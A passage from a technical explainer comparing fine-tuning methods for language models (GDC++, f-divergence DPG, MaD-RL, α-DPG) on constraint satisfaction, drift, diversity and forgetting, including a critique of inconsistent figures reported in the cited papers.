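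Ziegler's method had the larger excess on the four tasks with common features, where a limit of 6 nats is far more than the constraint requires. The limit was much tighter for the rare words. On "WikiLeaks", no policy with a drift of 6.03 nats could exceed about 72% satisfaction, and Ziegler's method reached 68%. These results support the claim that GDC++ drifted less in the tested configuration, but do not establish that it would satisfy constraints more often at equal drift.

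Training length may also matter. In the 2021 experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, GDC's average satisfaction was still rising when training stopped, so a longer run might have changed its position in such a comparison.

### Doubtful figures

The same formula shows an error in the base rates in Korbak and colleagues' main text, which are one text in 10,000 for "amazing" and one in 100,000 for "WikiLeaks". At those rates, GDC++ would have needed drifts of at least 5.7 and 8.3 nats to reach its reported satisfaction, but its reported drifts are 4.74 and 7.53. The table above uses the rates from the paper's supplement, which are ten times higher and consistent with the reported drifts. For "amazing", the higher rate also agrees with Khalifa and colleagues' earlier measurement. At that rate, a model that always uses the word needs a drift of at least 6.9 nats instead of 9.2.

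Even the higher rate is uncertain. Before training, the forward KL from the target should be log(1/Z), so the reported value of 6.02 for "amazing" implies a base rate of about one in 400. At that rate, both methods exceed the minimum by a larger margin, but GDC++ still exceeds it by slightly less than the other method.

Some of the forward KL figures are clearly wrong. Ziegler's method is listed with a forward KL of 0.00 on "WikiLeaks", which would mean that the policy matched the target exactly. The target always satisfies the constraint, but this policy did so only 68% of the time, so the true value must be at least log(1/0.68) ≈ 0.39. The untrained model is also listed at 0.00 on a task that requires every biography to be about science, although Khalifa and colleagues had found that only about 1% of such a model's biographies were about science.

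The supplement also states that GDC++ had a lower forward KL than GDC on all ten tasks, but in its figures GDC++ had 0.87 and GDC had 0.24 on the task that combines sports with a proportion of women. The drift and satisfaction figures have no comparable contradictions once the base rates are corrected, so they are better evidence than the forward KL figures.

### Results on proportions

For the tasks with target proportions, Korbak and colleagues scored progress towards each goal from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores within each task. A score of 0.81 therefore does not mean that 81% of the biographies were about women.

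| Goal | Base model score | GDC score / drift | GDC++ score / drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| 25% each for science, art, sports and business | 0.49 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.76 |
| All sports, 50% women | 0.22 | 0.87 / 2.65 | 0.85 / 2.35 |
| All science, 50% women | 0.09 | 0.68 / 3.92 | 0.70 / 3.83 |

GDC++ came close to the goal for the four topics but fell short on the others, most of all on science, which is rare in the base model. Its scores barely differed from GDC's, and diversity hardly changed, so the baseline's main measurable benefit at this batch size was slightly lower drift.

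In all ten tasks, the model generated text without a prompt, but most uses of language models involve one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* describes an extension called Conditional DPG, which defines a separate target for each prompt and minimizes the average divergence from these targets. Z also differs from prompt to prompt, so a single shared value would no longer be the average pseudo-reward for each one. Conditional DPG raised the share of Python functions that compile, and it did not reduce diversity.

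### Proportions with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also aim for proportions if the reward for one text depends on the other texts sampled with it. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, do this with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt. Their method sorts the answers into categories and rewards answers from categories that are too rare. One version uses the reward

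desired share / observed share − 1

This has the same form as the GDC++ weight for samples drawn from the policy, because dividing P(x)/π(x) − Z by Z gives p(x)/π(x) − 1. MaD-RL applies it to categories instead of individual texts, so its target does not specify which texts should appear in each category. A separate KL penalty limits drift from the starting model.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. The original model used English or Python almost every time, so they first gave it supervised training on examples in all five languages for each type of problem. When the target was 20% for each language, every version of the method came close on the mathematics problems.

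With this control, accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with reinforcement learning for correctness alone. Compared with the model after supervised training, it ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher. Some of the loss may come from using languages in which the model is weaker. In some runs, a category in the target also fell below 2% of answers. If a group has no answers from a category, the training can't reward any.

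GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, creates another problem. Subtracting it is harmless when each reward depends on only one answer. But when rewards depend on the whole group, changing one answer also changes the others' rewards, so the proof that the baseline adds no bias fails. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the update then favours answers that lower the other answers' rewards.

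The test used survey questions, where the goal was to reproduce the distribution of human answers. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from the untrained model's 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08.

Larger groups reduce the bias. The simplest MaD-RL reward is the desired share minus the observed share. With that reward and groups of 16, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that a model trained toward a 70/30 split would settle near 73/27, ignoring the reward for correctness and GRPO's other adjustments. Kulkarni and colleagues tested only goals that divide the answers equally among the desired categories. The bias cancels out for such goals, so their results do not show how accurately the method would reach unequal proportions.

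## Later tests of what causes forgetting

The 2022 experiments compared GDC++ and Ziegler's method as wholes. The two methods used different targets, divergences and limits on drift, so the results could not show which difference mattered. Later experiments varied fewer things at a time. Some measured forgetting as lost diversity, and others as lower scores on unrelated tasks.

### One target, several divergences

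In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) extended DPG to a large family of divergences by changing only the pseudo-reward in the update. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (the sum of each distribution's KL from their average). Their forward-KL version subtracts the known average of the pseudo-reward, as GDC++ does, so it amounts to the GDC++ update with samples drawn directly from the policy.

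In one task, the target multiplied the base model's probability for each text by the tenth power of a classifier's score for positive sentiment. For this target, training with reverse KL is the same as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This version produced the most positive texts but drifted far from the base model and lost the most entropy. It did well only on reverse KL, the divergence it was trained to reduce, whereas the other three versions reduced all four divergences. The ranking was the same for GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

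Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to give high alignment and low diversity, while forward KL tended to do the opposite. Jensen–Shannon fell in between, and no other version beat it on both measures in any experiment.

Forward KL did worse when every text had to contain a certain word. Go and colleagues tested four words, from "amazing", which appears in about one text in 1,000, to words more than ten times rarer. They left out reverse KL because it is infinite for GDC's yes/no target. Of the remaining three versions, the one trained to minimize forward KL did worst, even when the models were scored by forward KL. This suggests that the problem was with the training and not with the objective.

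Forward KL still lagged when the target was another model with the same architecture, which the policy could in principle copy exactly, so a weak network does not explain the gap. In that test, the reverse-KL model lost entropy early but later recovered. Larger batches made forward KL less noisy but did not close the gap.

### Noise in the pseudo-reward

Go and colleagues suggest that the shape of the pseudo-reward is responsible. The table gives its value for texts that are less or more likely under the target than under the policy. The values are shifted by a constant so that they are zero where the target and policy agree, which doesn't change the average update.

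| p(x)/π(x) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.92 |

Under forward KL, a text that the policy produces 100 times too rarely gets a weight of 99. The policy seldom samples such a text, so most batches contain none and an occasional batch contains one that outweighs everything else. The Jensen–Shannon weight grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the target's probability and the policy's. Reverse KL pushes the policy very hard away from texts that are unlikely under the target, which can reduce diversity. Total variation pushes equally hard however small the mismatch, so its updates are noisy when the policy is close to the target.

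With a yes/no constraint, this difference takes time to appear. All valid texts start with the same ratio, so once the baseline is subtracted, forward KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon all push the policy in the same direction and differ only in step size. Their directions start to differ when the policy has made some valid texts much rarer than others.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the same unbounded ratio in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which added a term to GRPO that pulls the policy's probabilities within each group of answers towards a target based on their rewards. They measured the mismatch by squared error because the forward-KL weight can grow without limit. On a set of hard combinatorial problems, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. Their target leaves out the base model, so the result provides little evidence about whether GDC preserves that model's abilities.

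### Coverage against precision in theorem proving

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2022 comparison, returned to the question with a larger model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They took 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. As in GDC, the target for each problem was the base model restricted to correct proofs.

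Their method, α-DPG, moves between the two directions of KL by means of a number α. Its pseudo-reward is

min((p/π)^(1−α) − 1, 10)

At α = 0, this is the forward-KL weight with a cap. As α approaches 1, all correct proofs come to count equally, as they do under a yes/no reward. At α = 0.999, for example, a ratio of 100 becomes 1.005, while a ratio of zero stays zero.

The researchers measured precision by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage by pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The last column gives the entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs, which measures how varied they were.

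| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty made many problems easier for the model but left it unable to solve some that it could solve before. The GRPO model solved 162 of the 200 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 173 and overtook it once each had 16 attempts. On one problem the researchers inspected, 16 samples from the GRPO model were all the same proof. The model with α = 0.25 solved 177 problems, the most of any method, but gained much less precision.

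A strong KL penalty had nearly the same effect as a low α. With β = 0.1, GRPO solved 174 problems, compared with 176 for α-DPG at α = 0 (forward KL), and its proofs were only slightly less varied. A two-problem margin is too small to show that preserving coverage in reinforcement learning requires a different divergence. The GRPO model and the α-DPG model with α = 0.25 each failed on only three problems that the base model could solve. The large loss of coverage came from training without a KL penalty or with α close to 1, which is nearly equivalent.

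Without the cap on the pseudo-reward, α-DPG was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. GDC had controlled the noise by sampling from a separate proposal, but Kruszewski and colleagues used the cap instead to avoid keeping another copy of the model in memory. Because the cap makes every ratio above 11 count the same at α = 0, that setting is not quite forward KL. The evidence also comes from only one base model and one kind of task.

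### Forgetting on unrelated tasks

To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either reinforcement learning (GRPO with no KL penalty) or supervised fine-tuning. They tried dozens of settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the old benchmark scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

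The supervised models, however, learned from answers written by other models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, so the comparison changed the target as well as the algorithm. To separate the two, the researchers built a small task in which a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different distributions were fully correct. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had already learned to classify.

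In this toy task, the KL from the base model on the new task predicted forgetting under both kinds of training with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Changes in the network's weights predicted it much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, KL predicted forgetting with a lower R² of 0.71.

These figures use KL(a, π), whereas drift is KL(π, a). Drift predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93. It also suits GDC better, because it stays finite for a policy that exactly matches GDC's yes/no target, while KL(a, π) is infinite.

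The researchers then ran supervised training with the best possible labels. For each image, they kept the base model's relative probabilities among the correct digits and gave the incorrect digits zero probability, which is exactly GDC's target distribution. Supervised training on samples from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

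The weaker correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing*, which tested Llama and Qwen models, corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line, compared with the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues got from a curve. One Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 after supervised training on general-knowledge questions, yet lost 14 points on other tasks. A Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and lost nothing. Differences in answer length may account for part of this, since KL is summed over an answer's tokens.

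### Fresh samples

Both groups tried to find out which difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training protects old abilities. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version of REINFORCE that trains only on the policy's own correct answers. This caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. So the reduction in forgetting came from on-policy data, not from learning from mistakes.

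The experiments in *Retaining by Doing* support the same conclusion. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed how much the models learned or forgot, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little, but this is less impressive because they often learned less than models trained with GRPO.

The same researchers also trained models on their own correct answers, using supervised training on five sampled answers per question from the base model, with the wrong ones removed. These models forgot far more than models trained with reinforcement learning. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points under GRPO. When the researchers drew new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch (one pass through the questions), most of the forgetting disappeared,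 and the models still learned as much as with ordinary supervised training.

To explain why fresh samples should help, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a yes/no reward converges to the closest fully correct distribution, even without a KL penalty. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions. The proof also treats each update as a nearly complete refit of the policy to its own correct samples, and a small gradient step behaves differently.

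In the four-text example, suppose each text has its own adjustable logit (the score that determines its probability) and training follows the average REINFORCE gradient. C starts three times as likely as D, so its logit at first rises three times as fast. By the time 99% of outputs satisfy the constraint, C is more than 100 times as likely as D. The drift is then about 1.8 nats, more than the necessary 1.5 but far less than the 3.0 for a model that always produces D. Reinforcement learning thus favours answers that were already likely under the base model, which limits drift, but it does not preserve their proportions. In the same setting, DPG's average update reaches zero only when C is three times as likely as D.

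Sampling noise can reduce variety further. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe the target of reinforcement learning as the current policy restricted to correct answers, so the target changes whenever the policy does. They first analyse a simpler case in which a model trains on all its own samples, unfiltered. The average update is zero, but under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, the noise lowers expected entropy at each step. GDC++ is partly protected from this loss of entropy because its target stays fixed and its updates vanish once the policy matches that target.

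### The case against reverse KL

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead attribute forgetting partly to the usual reverse KL penalty, which lets a policy drop many of the base model's answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries, then tested it on mathematics. A problem counts as solved if any of 8 to 64 attempts succeeds, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks.

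| Training on database queries | Average mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.35 |
| GRPO | 52.37 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 48.45 |
| Forward-KL penalty | 60.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon penalty | 60.23 |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting here, whereas *Retaining by Doing* found almost none. Different measures may explain much of this conflict. *Retaining by Doing* scored single answers, and the theorem-proving results show that a model can do better with a single attempt at each problem, yet solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

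The table doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence either. The forward-KL method finds questions that the base model answers correctly at least six times out of eight and trains the policy to reproduce a stored correct answer from the base model on each. On the harder questions, it uses reinforcement learning with no penalty. The policy therefore rehearses old answers while it learns new ones, and this rehearsal could reduce forgetting regardless of the divergence used.

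Reverse KL was not always harmful. On the benchmark that matched the training data, the model trained with it solved 71.8% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 71.6% for forward KL and 67.7% for GRPO. Li and colleagues used a small weight of 0.01 for the reverse-KL penalty because weights above 0.02 held back learning. That fits the Lean results, where a weight of 0.1 preserved coverage but eliminated much of the gain in precision.

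### What carries over to GDC++

Supervised training on the base model's own correct answers has the same target as GDC and uses the same divergence, the forward KL. It did poorly in *Retaining by Doing*, but on the toy digit task, supervised training with the same target and divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The poor result is therefore not clear evidence against GDC++.

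The number of possible answers probably explains the contrast. An image in the toy task has only ten possible labels, so samples from the target represent it well. A language model can answer a question in an enormous number of ways, so five samples show little about the distribution of answers. A model that trains on them repeatedly can memorize them, much as GPT-2 did with the texts containing "amazing". Keeping every correct answer also gives easy questions more weight, and questions with no correct sample drop out.

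GDC++ keeps drawing new samples from a proposal that it updates, so it resembles the version with fresh answers in each epoch, which forgot little. But that version gives every correct answer the same weight, while GDC++ gives more weight to answers that have become too rare. This weighting protects the base model's proportions but also produces the noise that hindered forward KL on rare words.

The closest test of this combination in a modern model is α-DPG at α = 0, which uses GDC's target, fresh samples and a capped forward-KL weight. It preserved coverage in theorem proving, but Kruszewski and colleagues did not measure whether the model got worse at other tasks.
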